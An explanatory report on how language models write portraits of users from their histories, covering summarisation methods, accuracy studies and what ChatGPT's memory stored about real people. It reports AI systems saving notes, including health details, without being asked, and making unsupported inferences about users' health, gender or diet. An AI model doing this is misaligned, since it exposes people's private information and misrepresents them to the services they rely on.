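# User portraits written by language models: accuracy, stereotyping and privacy

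## What a machine-written user portrait is

A user portrait is a short description of one person, in ordinary language, that a language model writes from that person's past conversations, ratings or purchases. For example, part of a real portrait, condensed here, describes a user who lives in Half Moon Bay, California, writes software and has a strong interest in databases. He cooks, experiments with cocktails, and is "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans".

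ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, compiled a portrait of the programmer Simon Willison from chats dated between June 2024 and April 2025. Willison got the text by asking the chatbot to print it verbatim, as he describes in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025). He thought the summary reasonably well judged, but pointed out that he has interests other than pelicans.

The material behind a portrait is the user history. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, sort it into facts about the person and their relationships, past dialogues with the model, things the person has written elsewhere (reviews, comments), and records such as ratings. The model that condenses this material is the summariser. In a lightly simplified version of their notation, a personalised assistant computes its answer y to a question q as

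y = f(q ⊕ φ(C))

where C is the user history, φ is the summariser, f is the model that answers, and ⊕ means that the question and the portrait go into f together. The two models can be the same one, but need not be. If the portrait is the only channel, the answer depends on the history solely through φ(C). Whatever the summariser leaves out, the answering model never sees, and whatever the summariser makes up, the answering model has no way to check.

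### Why systems summarise

Instead of using a portrait, a system could paste the user's whole history in front of every question. Hayashi and Shin (2026), in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, give the usual objections: it costs money on every request, long histories exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, and models use long inputs unevenly, so accuracy depends on where the relevant passage appears. Engineers at the job network LinkedIn add that a member's profile and professional records often repeat each other. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* that this repetition obscures the useful signals. Their summariser's output settled at about 150 tokens per member, or roughly a hundred words.

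Hayashi and Shin tested how much is lost when a model gets a summary of a user's conversations instead of the full history. They invented users with histories averaging about 157,000 characters and wrote 180 questions, each asking a model to pick which of four replies best suited the user. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 21.7% right with no history, 50.0% with a summary about a twentieth as long as the full history, and 54.4% with the full history. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra got 43.3% with either the summary or the full history. The differences between summary and full history are small and not statistically significant, so summarizing lost little on this test. Both models did better when given only the short passage that contained the relevant preference, scoring 70.0% and 58.9% respectively.

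Some large losses don't show in the averages. They occur because the summariser has to decide what matters before anyone has asked the question. One invented user had mentioned in passing a preference for modern skincare over traditional remedies. The summary left this out and dwelt on the user's love of mixed-media art, and both models then got a skincare question wrong. A more serious problem arose when users had asked the assistant to forget a preference. On those questions, accuracy was 33.3 points lower with the summary than with the full history, since a summary can keep the preference but omit the request to forget it. There were only 30 such questions, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the explanation is plausible.

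### Text instead of numbers

Compressing a user's history into prose, rather than numbers, lets the user check the result. Recommender systems, the software that picks songs or films for people, have long compressed each user into an embedding, a list of numbers learned from behaviour. Nobody can find the entry for "likes jazz" in such a list. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the numbers with a paragraph short enough for the user to read and correct. Its definition includes the length limit because a longer text holds more information but fewer people will bother to check it.

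Most studies since then have found that recommendations based on portraits are about as good as those from existing methods, and sometimes better, according to *SteerEval* (2026), though the main intended benefit is still transparency. In *Textual User Taste*, published by the music service Spotify, Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues (2026) trained the same ranking model on embeddings, on portraits and on both. They measured how near the top it placed the right track, on a scale where 1 means always first and 0.5 means always second. The model scored 0.956 with embeddings, 0.937 with portraits and 0.962 with both, so portraits were slightly less accurate on their own but improved the results when added to embeddings.

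A second Spotify test checked whether the portraits describe individual listeners. A language model ranked five tracks, one of which the listener went on to play. The model scored 0.656 with no portrait, 0.776 with the listener's own, and 0.477 with a stranger's. Random ordering would score about 0.46, so a stranger's portrait left the model barely better than chance and worse off than with no portrait.

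Prose portraits are also easier to move between systems than embeddings, because any language model can read a paragraph. Arora and colleagues point out that when engineers retrain the model that produces embeddings, the numbers change meaning and every system that uses them needs recalibrating. Radlinski and colleagues imagined people keeping their own summary and giving it to whichever services they chose. But a company or a thief can copy a paragraph just as easily and read it without special software. An embedding is much harder to exploit without the model that goes with it.

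People can edit their portraits, but the edits may barely change what a system recommends. Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, had language models write portraits from people's reviews, then trained a recommender to predict ratings from the portraits. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, confirmed that the portraits predict ratings nearly as well as the raw reviews do. They then edited one portrait, changing a fan of romantic comedies into a fan of crime thrillers, and had the system score 330 titles again. Predicted ratings rose by about the same amount for romance, action and crime, and the share of crime titles in the top fifty rose only from 28% to 30%. The researchers attribute this to the training objective, which had taught the system how generously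 a person rates but very little about which titles that person would choose.

Requests such as "more jazz" worked better in Spotify's test, raising the share of matching tracks among the top twenty from 56% to 74% on average. But "no electronic music" pushed recommendations *towards* electronic music, because the test system turned the edited text back into an embedding that reflected the topic but not the "no".

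Ordinary ambiguity causes misreadings too. "Star Wars" can mean one film, a series or a fictional universe, and people disagree about what counts as funny. Radlinski and colleagues observe that a system can misinterpret even a description the user has inspected.

### How the portrait reaches the assistant

A chatbot normally receives its portrait of the user through the system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. Users don't usually see this prompt. The memory feature in chat products builds on it by storing notes about a user and reusing them in later chats. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) described an early version. The system prompt gave ChatGPT a tool called "bio" for saving notes, which then reappeared in future conversations. Users could list the notes and delete them one by one.

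By the following spring, ChatGPT was also adding a running summary of past chats to every new one, whether or not it was relevant to the request. Willison uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The resulting picture had a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay" in the background. When he asked why, the chatbot replied that the sign matched the setting and that he had mentioned being there before. The fact about him was correct, but he hadn't wanted it in the picture.

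### What people say and what they do

Part of a user history is stated preferences, meaning what a person says they want. Much of the rest is behaviour, from which a summariser can infer revealed preferences, meaning what the person's choices suggest they want. If the two differ, no single portrait can match both. Radlinski and colleagues note that users may not endorse a summary that is faithful to their behaviour, and that a summary they do endorse may not predict their later choices.

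In one worked example, an imaginary viewer likes *The Shawshank Redemption* and dislikes *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*. The generated summary says this person likes films about prison and dislikes romantic comedies, Second World War films and complicated plots, which fits the ratings reasonably well. The viewer then rewrites the summary, adding details that a few thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could not have revealed: refined romantic comedies are fine, but drunken antics are not; violence is acceptable if the cinematography is good enough; and Pixar films are welcome, except that the viewer has already seen them all.

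Behavioural data can also mislead because it describes the account rather than the person. Spotify lets listeners exclude tracks, such as sleep sounds and children's favourite songs, from its profile of their taste. When it writes portraits, it keeps listeners' own notes separate from their listening data so that the summariser can distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that explicit preferences are informative but sparse, so developers often rely on implicit signals. The data can also skew positive. In the reviews that Ramos and colleagues used, the average rating was 4 out of 5, and the vast majority of the resulting portraits listed only likes.

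### From message to observation to inference

Suppose Alice asks a chatbot to help her write an email to her manager requesting sick leave. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, describes two steps that can follow. The model first makes an observation, taking directly from the message the fact that Alice is asking her manager for sick leave. It then combines that observation with general knowledge about workplaces and how people write to their bosses to make inferences about things she never stated: her role at work, how she gets on with her manager, and her health.

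In a fuller version of the case, a user mentions that she woke up with a fever again and that she can still send a client handoff tonight. The researchers' software infers that she may feel work pressure while sick, with 78% confidence, and that she may have an ongoing health problem. The second inference seems to rest largely on the word "again".

The scheme adapts work by Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, whose software monitors a person's screen and writes statements about them, each with a confidence score. When a wedding invitation appears, the software gives a confidence of 1.0 to the statement that the user is invited to a friend's wedding and 0.4 to the statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. Shaikh and colleagues treat the raw screenshot as the observation, so both statements count as inferences. Monteiro and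 colleagues extract plain facts first, so they would count the invitation as an observation. The usage of Monteiro and colleagues suits portraits better, because a portrait mixes observations and inferences, and the grammar doesn't mark which is which. A portrait can state the inference "Alice has a chronic illness" in the same factual form as the observation "Alice asked for sick leave".

Some inferences about a user are safe, such as concluding that someone requesting sick leave has a job. The problem is over-inference, a claim about the user that the available evidence does not support.

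### From recommender research to mass products

At the start of 2024, portraits were mostly a topic for recommender researchers. ChatGPT's saved notes launched that April, and a year later the chatbot began drawing on past chats in general. In 2026 it gained a summary page that users can read and correct. The page is part of a background process that, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, serves a product with hundreds of millions of users. Recommender companies scaled up over the same period. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports live tests at Google on a video platform with billions of users, where each portrait lists a viewer's existing interests and new topics the model predicts the viewer might like. Spotify has deployed written portraits to millions of listeners, and chose New Zealand for the first trial of a version they can see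 and correct.

### Three questions to ask of a portrait

Alice's portrait might now include the claims that she has recurring health problems, is nervous around her manager, and prefers short emails. The first question is whether anything she wrote supports each claim. Someone could settle that by checking the portrait against her history, without asking her.

A portrait can have solid evidence behind every line and still omit the one thing Alice cares about, such as wanting her emails to sound like her. The test of whether it captures what she wants has to be her own judgement or what she later chooses.

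The portrait also exposes Alice, and may expose her manager. Better evidence doesn't reduce this risk. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were uncomfortable with some inferences they had rated accurate. If Alice does have recurring health problems, the line about them is more dangerous in the wrong hands than an incorrect guess would be.

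## How a model turns a history into a portrait

Turning a user history into a portrait that an assistant can use takes six steps. Developers select the history and write a prompt for the summariser, which writes the portrait. The system stores the portrait, inserts it into later conversations and updates it as new material arrives. Any of these steps can drop something the person cares about or add something the person never said.

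An invented user, Robin, tells a chatbot to keep its answers short. Robin gets help debugging a spreadsheet for a school fundraiser, asks for a vegetarian recipe for Saturday's guests, and asks about a sore knee after a run. Four times, the chatbot shows two answers and prompts Robin to choose the better one. Robin chooses the longer answer three times.

### Selecting the history

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, printed the full prompt behind their portraits, so the early steps are easy to follow in their work. They started from PRISM, an older dataset for which 1,500 people in 75 countries filled in a survey and then chatted with language models. Participants rated up to four answers to their opening message and two more at each later turn. The summariser was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and for each person it received:

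- demographics, such as age, gender, education and marital status
- the person's own account of their values and of how they want an AI to behave
- the dialogues
- the choices at each turn, with the preferred answer set against the rejected ones, plus any written feedback

Chatbot companies rarely have a survey like this, but they may have other information about a user. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Email is a risky source because other people write most of it. When Shaikh and colleagues used software to build user models from inboxes, the software treated a phishing message as evidence of one participant's interests, with confidence the participant called "decently high".

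Developers can also leave things out. According to notes that Willison cites, ChatGPT's 2025 record of recent conversations contained the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies. A summariser working only from that record could not detect that Robin picks longer answers. Anthropic filters by subject instead. Its assistant Claude does not store information about health, religion, political beliefs and similar topics unless the user switches this on, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). By default, Robin's sore knee should therefore not reach Claude's memory. Some subjects, including criminal history and immigration status, stay out even with the setting on, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

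### The prompt

Kirk and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a "comprehensive user portrait" focused on how the person chooses between AI answers. Working first from what the person had supplied, GPT-4o had to extract age, gender and education, find "core values and worldviews" in the self-description, and work out what style of answer the person wants. It then had to compare the answers the person chose with those they rejected, looking for preferences about structure, position and density of information.

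The researchers then openly asked for inference. GPT-4o had to connect explicit preferences with "implicit tendencies", identify stable patterns across conversations, and "Infer unstated or hidden preferences based on behavior and feedback". It also had to distinguish facts clearly from inferred conclusions, but the researchers wanted coherent paragraphs rather than a list and gave it no labels for marking which was which. Each paragraph could have up to 150 words, with no limit on the number of paragraphs.

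The prompt ends with an example portrait that opens by calling the user a "mature male". A summariser that imitates it will tend to begin with age and gender. This wasn't a problem in PRISM, because participants had given both in the survey. Robin has mentioned neither, so the same prompt would push the summariser to guess them.

A prompt for purchase histories calls for even more inference. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated thousands of shoppers with language models and gave each one a portrait based on a real customer's purchases and reviews. One principle in their prompt, "Inference over Extraction", is that the summariser should work out the psychological drivers behind the purchases, not simply list them. It should also use only the purchase history, hedge the first-person portraits with phrases such as "I seem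 to be", and write roughly 200 to 300 words.

These rules conflict. A list of board games doesn't show the buyer's psychological drivers, so the summariser can only supply them from general knowledge about people who buy board games. In the sample portrait, the customer "likely" enjoys family time and social gatherings. The next line, "I value learning and growth", has no such hedge, although it rests on the same sort of evidence.

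### What comes out

The sample portrait in *PRISM-X* is of a retired man aged 55 to 64 who has a vocational education and has never married. In a short text printed beside it, he writes that people are stronger in unity and more likely to achieve their goals through teamwork. GPT-4o turned his data into two paragraphs totalling a little over 200 words. The first repeats his demographics and describes him as valuing cooperation above individualism and wanting factuality, clarity, "cohesive grammar" and no negative language or slang. According to the second, he favours informative, concise and neutral answers and tends to reject those that are "overly verbose" or stray into opinion.

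Some of this may not come from the man. The example in the prompt also features collaborative principles, factuality, clarity, coherence, correct grammar and a dislike of negative language. Perhaps the researchers based the example on his data. The overlap would then be harmless for him, but the prompt would have contained his traits when GPT-4o described everyone else. Or perhaps GPT-4o copied the example. Kirk and colleagues did not print his dialogues, so readers can't tell from the sample alone which happened.

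The remark about verbosity is odd too. The models in PRISM had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words, so he can't have had many long ones to reject.

Given Robin's history and a similar prompt, a summariser might write:

> Robin wants short answers and is comfortable with spreadsheets. She is a mother in her thirties and is helping with a school fundraiser. She is vegetarian and planned a vegetarian meal for guests. She runs for exercise and has chronic knee pain.

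The history supports some of the portrait's eight claims much better than others. The section on claims that go beyond what the user said checks each one. The portrait leaves out Robin's choices between answers, three of which are hard to reconcile with its first claim. A summariser might omit these choices because it treats an explicit request as decisive, or because its input did not include them.

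### Storing the text and putting it to use

A stored portrait is ordinary text, but products divide it differently. *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces the four headings ChatGPT used in 2025: response preferences, highlights of past topics, "Helpful User Insights" and interaction metadata. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, a workspace for related chats, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?*. If Robin did the fundraiser work inside a project, Claude's memory of it would stay out of unrelated conversations.

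*PRISM-X* put the portrait into the system prompt, along with the person's raw demographics and preferences for AI models. The answering model, a version of Meta's Llama, had to use this information without mentioning it. It also had to keep its answers to about 50 words, so the portrait could have little effect on their length. Returning participants ranked assistants with personal information in the prompt no higher than a generic one, a result discussed in a later section.

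Some systems fetch personal details only when they seem useful. Willison noted in 2025 that Claude, unlike ChatGPT, looked up past chats through tool calls that the user could see. ChatGPT has since moved closer to this approach, and according to OpenAI's help page, it now looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response.

The last step is updating the portrait. Kirk and colleagues worked from PRISM answers that were two years old by the time participants came back. Yang and colleagues updated their simulated shoppers' portraits at regular intervals, using the choices made so far and keeping the original portrait as an anchor. In their simulation, the portrait also helps determine those choices, so an early mistake could produce evidence that seems to confirm it.

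### Notes written during a chat

The simplest alternative to a full portrait is a list of single notes. Dash et al. (2026) distinguish notes that a user asks for from those the system writes on its own. In 2024, ChatGPT relied on strong cues to save notes, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. This method tends to save whatever sounds like a standing instruction or a lasting fact. It would probably keep the request for short answers from Robin's history, but might save nothing about the choices, since no single message expresses them.

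A note also stays the same until someone changes it. OpenAI's FAQ, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*, gives the example of a list containing both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Both were true when the user said them, but the assistant has to work out which still matters.

### Dreaming: rewriting the portrait in the background

OpenAI's answer was "dreaming", the background process behind ChatGPT's summary page. It goes through many conversations and rewrites the whole memory. The 2025 version only supplemented the saved notes, but the one launched in June 2026 began to replace them. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to carry useful context from one chat to the next, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" should become "You went to Singapore in July 2026",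 and ChatGPT should stop giving the user restaurant tips for Singapore.

OpenAI tests each goal with questions whose right answer depends on the user's past. It gives the model credit for using the relevant context correctly, for example by suggesting vegetarian meals when a vegetarian asks for meal ideas. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 notes to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new system. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On questions where the passage of time matters, the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

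These gains are large, but they measure whether ChatGPT uses what is in its memory, not how often that memory contains something the user never said. In OpenAI's vegetarian example, the user has declared "I'm vegetarian". Robin only asked for a vegetarian recipe to serve to guests. If the background process recorded Robin as vegetarian, ChatGPT could follow that false preference perfectly. Each rewrite of the memory could introduce this error by keeping the word "vegetarian" and omitting that the recipe was for guests.

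Besides correcting the summary, users can mark a detail "Don't mention this again". The summary doesn't show the whole memory, and OpenAI's help page says it may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for display. Rewriting also loses the exact wording that some people relied on. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user objected that they had used the old list as a "lightweight configuration layer", in effect a page of settings, rather than for casual personalisation. Users can return to the old list where OpenAI offers that option.

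### Statements with confidence scores

The General User Model, a system by Shaikh and colleagues, keeps its statements about a person separate rather than merging them into a finished paragraph. Each statement has a confidence score, the reasoning behind it, links to the supporting evidence and a decay score for how quickly it goes out of date. One component proposes statements from new material, a second retrieves older statements on the same subject, and a third uses the new statements to revise the older ones.

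In one worked example, the system has already noted, with confidence 6 out of 10, that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing. It then notes, also with confidence 6, that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It revises this to say that the user is "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with confidence 10. The conclusion may well be right (the first author admits to the habit), but it is broader than either statement behind it, and the system now treats it as certain. If Robin asked about the knee again a month later, the same process could lead the system to record a chronic condition on the basis of two questions.

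When an application asks for relevant statements, the system ranks them by

adjusted relevance = r × exp(−α × k × t)

where r is how well the statement matches the query, t is its age in days, α is its decay score and k is a constant, set to 2. A higher α therefore makes a statement fade faster. Strangely, some of the paper's examples use the scale in the opposite direction, giving the highest score to the lasting fact that someone is a PhD student. The intention is clear enough: Robin's plans for Saturday should soon sink down the ranking, while a liking for running should stay near the top.

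To test the method, 18 people ran the system on their last 200 emails. Each judged ten of its statements, along with twenty from simplified versions. They marked 76% of the full system's statements as accurate. The version without retrieval did about as well (73%), as did the version without retrieval or revision (74%), though participants preferred the full system's statements in side-by-side comparisons.

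The full system's main advantage was in its confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for the version without retrieval. A system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have done almost as well, scoring about 0.18. The highest confidence scores were informative, though, since participants judged every statement with confidence 10, the top of the scale, to be correct. Most of the error came from the system being too unsure of true statements.

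A confidence score favours claims with good evidence, which improves on a prompt that only asks for hidden preferences, but it doesn't favour important claims. Shaikh and colleagues point out that a system could be accurate by reporting that someone is using a computer. Some of their models also concentrated on one side of a person's life, such as finances or a recent purchase, because those topics filled the inbox. A long afternoon of debugging could likewise make the fundraiser look like the centre of Robin's life.

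### Personas inferred from choices

A summariser can also work mainly from which answers a person prefers. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a user's question and two answers, and asked it to guess which one the user had picked and why (*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*). They discarded the explanations that came with wrong guesses, repeated the process on ten random subsets of the user's choices, and kept the set of explanations that best predicted choices they had held back.

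The model used the surviving explanations to write a short portrait, which Ryan and colleagues call a persona. It then searched for the past choices that worked best as examples alongside the persona. Finally, a judging model received the persona and the examples and predicted the user's other choices.

The filter addresses a basic difficulty with choices, which is that they come without reasons. Robin may have picked the longer answers for their length, or because they happened to include the spreadsheet formula. An explanation that fails on other choices is probably wrong. One that succeeds could still be wrong, especially as most users in the study had supplied only a handful of choices. (Robin's four would have fallen short of the minimum of five.)

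Ryan and colleagues tested the method on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and on about 720 people from PRISM. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judging model, it predicted this share of choices correctly:

| What the judging model received | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Notes imitating ChatGPT's memory | 57.6% | 54.2% |
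| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, and low accuracy is expected because the researchers deliberately kept pairs on which other models disagreed. The margins of error are about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and just over 1 for PRISM. The results are still a problem for portraits, because the improvement came from the past choices, and adding a persona to them didn't help. Personas looked more useful with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, when it used persona-writing instructions that the researchers had tuned on the larger model. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena then rose from 54% with no information to 59% with a persona alone.

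PRISM participants had also written down what they wanted from an AI, so Ryan and colleagues checked the personas against those statements. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated a persona a strong match for its own user's statement 56% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for a randomly chosen user. So the personas contain some information specific to their users, but much of their content would also fit other users.

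For Robin, this method would probably produce a portrait of someone who likes thorough answers. It could leave out the request for short ones, because the method keeps personas that predict choices well and the request predicts them badly.

### Training the summariser to predict

All the methods so far use a summariser that developers steer with instructions. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *RLPF*, changed the summariser itself through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Their summariser, a small Google model called Gemini Nano-2, read a list of 50 films, books or places that a person had rated and wrote a summary s. A larger model, which the training did not change, read only the summary and had to pick the person's next item, y, from four options. The reward was

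r(s) = r_pred(s, y) + w × r_len(s)

The first term is 1 if the larger model picks the right item and 0 if it doesn't. The second depends on length:

r_len(s) = min[C, β × (L − l)]

where l is the length of the summary, L is a target length, β sets how strongly length counts and C caps the bonus, so that the summariser gains nothing by shrinking its text indefinitely. The weight w balances brevity against prediction. A further penalty kept the summariser close to its original behaviour, to stop it from finding strange ways to earn the reward.

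Predictions from the trained model's summaries were on average 13.4% better than those from the untrained model's summaries. They were also 12.4% better than predictions from the full list of 50 items, although the summaries were 74% shorter. This is presumably because the larger model predicts poorly from a long, noisy list.

Wu and colleagues then tested the summaries on 19 combinations of task and dataset not used in training, and found improvements over the untrained summariser in 16. For example, a summariser trained on book purchases raised accuracy in predicting the next CD from 40% to 57%. A model trained directly to predict the next item, without a summary, reached 94% on that task but failed completely on the others. Describing the person in words seems to preserve information that is useful elsewhere.

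The summary doesn't preserve everything. One of the three tests that got worse was guessing a film viewer's age, where accuracy fell from 27% to 25%. The training rewarded the summariser for keeping clues about age only if they helped to predict the next film. Some people would be glad to see those clues go, but the summary could also lose other details that matter to the person and don't help to predict the next item. If Robin had once asked a bookshop's system never to recommend diet books, the training would reward keeping that request only if it improved the predictions.

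The effect on factual accuracy is harder to judge. Before training, summaries sometimes mentioned popular films, such as *The Godfather*, that were not in the person's history. This happened less after training. When Gemini 1.5 Pro compared pairs of summaries, it rated the trained version more factual than the untrained one in 61% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. Wu and colleagues argue that a summary has to be factually consistent to support accurate predictions. That is plausible for lists of films, but the reward never checks a claim against the history, and some invented details and repetition remained after training. If the line "She is a mother in her thirties" helps the larger model guess that Robin's next purchase is a children's book, the summariser gets the full reward even if Robin is a teacher with no children.

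## What ChatGPT has stored about real users

Portraits of real users are hard to study because they are kept in private accounts. But under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, and some ChatGPT users have given their copies to researchers. These copies include the short notes ChatGPT saved about each person.

### Notes from 65 people

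*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT exports of 80 people. All had signed up through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and all had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it. Most were men, most were under 35, and nearly all lived in Europe or the United States.

ChatGPT saved notes by calling its "bio" tool, and the export records each call. Dash and colleagues searched for the tool's confirmation messages, then traced each one back to the note and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 notes, belonging to 65 of the 80 people. In the conversations that produced notes, ChatGPT wrote one for about every eleven user messages. The count presumably includes some notes that users later deleted, since it comes from the records of ChatGPT saving them.

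Only 84 notes, or 4%, followed a message in which the user seemed to ask for one. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". This method is rough, especially since the words they list are all English and 30 of the 65 people mostly wrote in other languages. But even if the search missed as many requests as it found, ChatGPT would still have saved more than nine in ten notes without being asked. OpenAI's policy allows this. In one example, a user types "I prefer work life balance", ChatGPT saves "User prefers work-life balance", and a notice in the chat says that the memory has changed. Users could therefore have seen ChatGPT save notes they didn't ask for.

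The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the legal definitions of personal data and special-category data, the kinds that EU law protects most strictly, and had it label every note. It found personal data, such as names and jobs, in 28% of the notes and special-category data in 7%. But 54% of the people with notes had at least one containing special-category data, and 35% had one about their health. The labels are approximate. When two researchers labelled 100 English notes by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time.

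The health notes seem to conflict with OpenAI's help page, which said in January 2026 that ChatGPT was trained not to remember sensitive details, such as health information, unless a user asked. About 140 of the 2,050 notes (7%) were labelled sensitive, so even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive matters, dozens of sensitive notes would remain unexplained. Mislabelling could account for some of these, but probably not all.

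Dash and colleagues also got smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking (for a tool that rewords revealing questions, covered in a later section). These models wrote a note for every message instead of one in eleven, yet the share of notes with sensitive content rose only from 28% to between 32% and 35%. If ChatGPT had been avoiding sensitive messages, the share should have risen more. But the smaller models learned from ChatGPT's notes, so they may have learned to avoid some sensitive content too.

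### "Psychological profiles"

The most widely repeated result is that 52% of the notes had psychological content. This category covers any mention of a mental state, in seven groups: emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal language. The last group includes a note that a user describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas. The category is therefore much broader than rich psychological insight into users, which is how Harrison Dupré (2026) reported it in *ChatGPT Is Building Detailed Psychological Profiles of Its Users*.

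Desires were by far the largest group, appearing in 73% of the psychological notes. GPT-4o was instructed to count goals and anything a person "wants, wishes, or prefers" as desires, so "User prefers concise answers" is a psychological note. Human labellers agreed with GPT-4o on these labels 93% of the time, so the labels are sound, but they don't measure how intimate a note is.

Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological notes, which is about 7% of all notes, or about 150. Some of these are intimate. One is about a user who has felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another is about a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions. What ChatGPT stored about some of these people can fairly be called a "psychological profile", but the term doesn't describe the typical note well.

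### Do the notes match what people wrote?

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the notes are "directly grounded" in what users wrote, but that figure is the average share of a note's words that also occur somewhere in the material the note came from. A note can therefore score highly and still be wrong. For example, "User is vegetarian" would score well for Robin because Robin's history contains the word "vegetarian".

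The result also depends heavily on what the researchers compared the notes with. They tried four versions of the comparison material, each adding to the one before. Separately, they had GPT-4o rate how well the same material supported each note, from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated).

| Material compared with the note | Share of the note's words found there | Average support rating |
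|---|---|---|
| The message that triggered the note | 47% | 3.40 |
| Plus the user's earlier messages in that conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| Plus earlier notes from that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| Plus earlier notes from other conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

The 84% comes from the bottom row, the "full history", which includes notes ChatGPT had written. The figure for the user's own messages in the conversation is only 63%. Some of the increase may be due to style, since ChatGPT's notes tend to begin with "User", a word people seldom use about themselves.

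Including old notes also makes the test partly circular. If ChatGPT wrongly recorded in March that Robin is vegetarian, and added in May that Robin wants ideas for vegetarian lunches, the March note would count as evidence for the May one. Dash and colleagues take the jump in word overlap as a sign that earlier notes may influence later ones.

GPT-4o's ratings are better evidence because they are based on what a note claims, not just its vocabulary. GPT-4o compared the notes with the full history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The circularity affects these figures too, but probably not by much, since adding the old notes raised the average rating only from 4.11 to 4.25. If the ratings are accurate, about one note in eleven had little or no support. That is roughly 185 notes, or nearly three for each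 person who had any.

Many of the weaker notes are small extrapolations. One user asked for cheap meals that would give more energy through the day, and ChatGPT noted that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. GPT-4o called this a logical inference. Another user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated weakly supported. Most people who ask this probably do like Nirvana, but someone making a playlist for a friend could send the same message. The saved note does not show that it came from a request for similar bands.

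Some low ratings are undeserved. One person uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT noted the person's name. GPT-4o rated the note unsupported, but it hadn't seen the file, which is probably where the name came from. Other ratings may be too high, because the donors had been chatting with GPT-4o and it may be biased towards inferences it would have made itself. Two researchers checked 50 notes, ten from each rating level, and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. That is reassuring, but ten notes per level is a small sample.

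None of these tests shows whether a note is true. The user may have been joking or writing on someone else's behalf, or may have changed since. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT's personalisation affects software development, 14 of the 20 participants had saved notes and read through them. They generally found the notes accurate, though several said some were out of date or came from one-off conversations that meant little to them. They were more worried about privacy and whether it was appropriate to keep the notes at all.

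### A larger and rougher count

*What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (Garimella, 2026) is a larger analysis of 12,112 notes from 766 users in countries including India, Brazil and Pakistan. OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled only 0.6% of the notes as showing any sign of a request, an even lower share than in the smaller study.

About 65% of the notes contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. A typical note described a user building an app with a particular programming tool. Names appeared in 14.6% of notes, jobs or employers in 5.8%, locations in 4.2%, and family details such as marriage or children in 3.7%. Most of the locations were vague, but 29 notes contained a postcode or an address.

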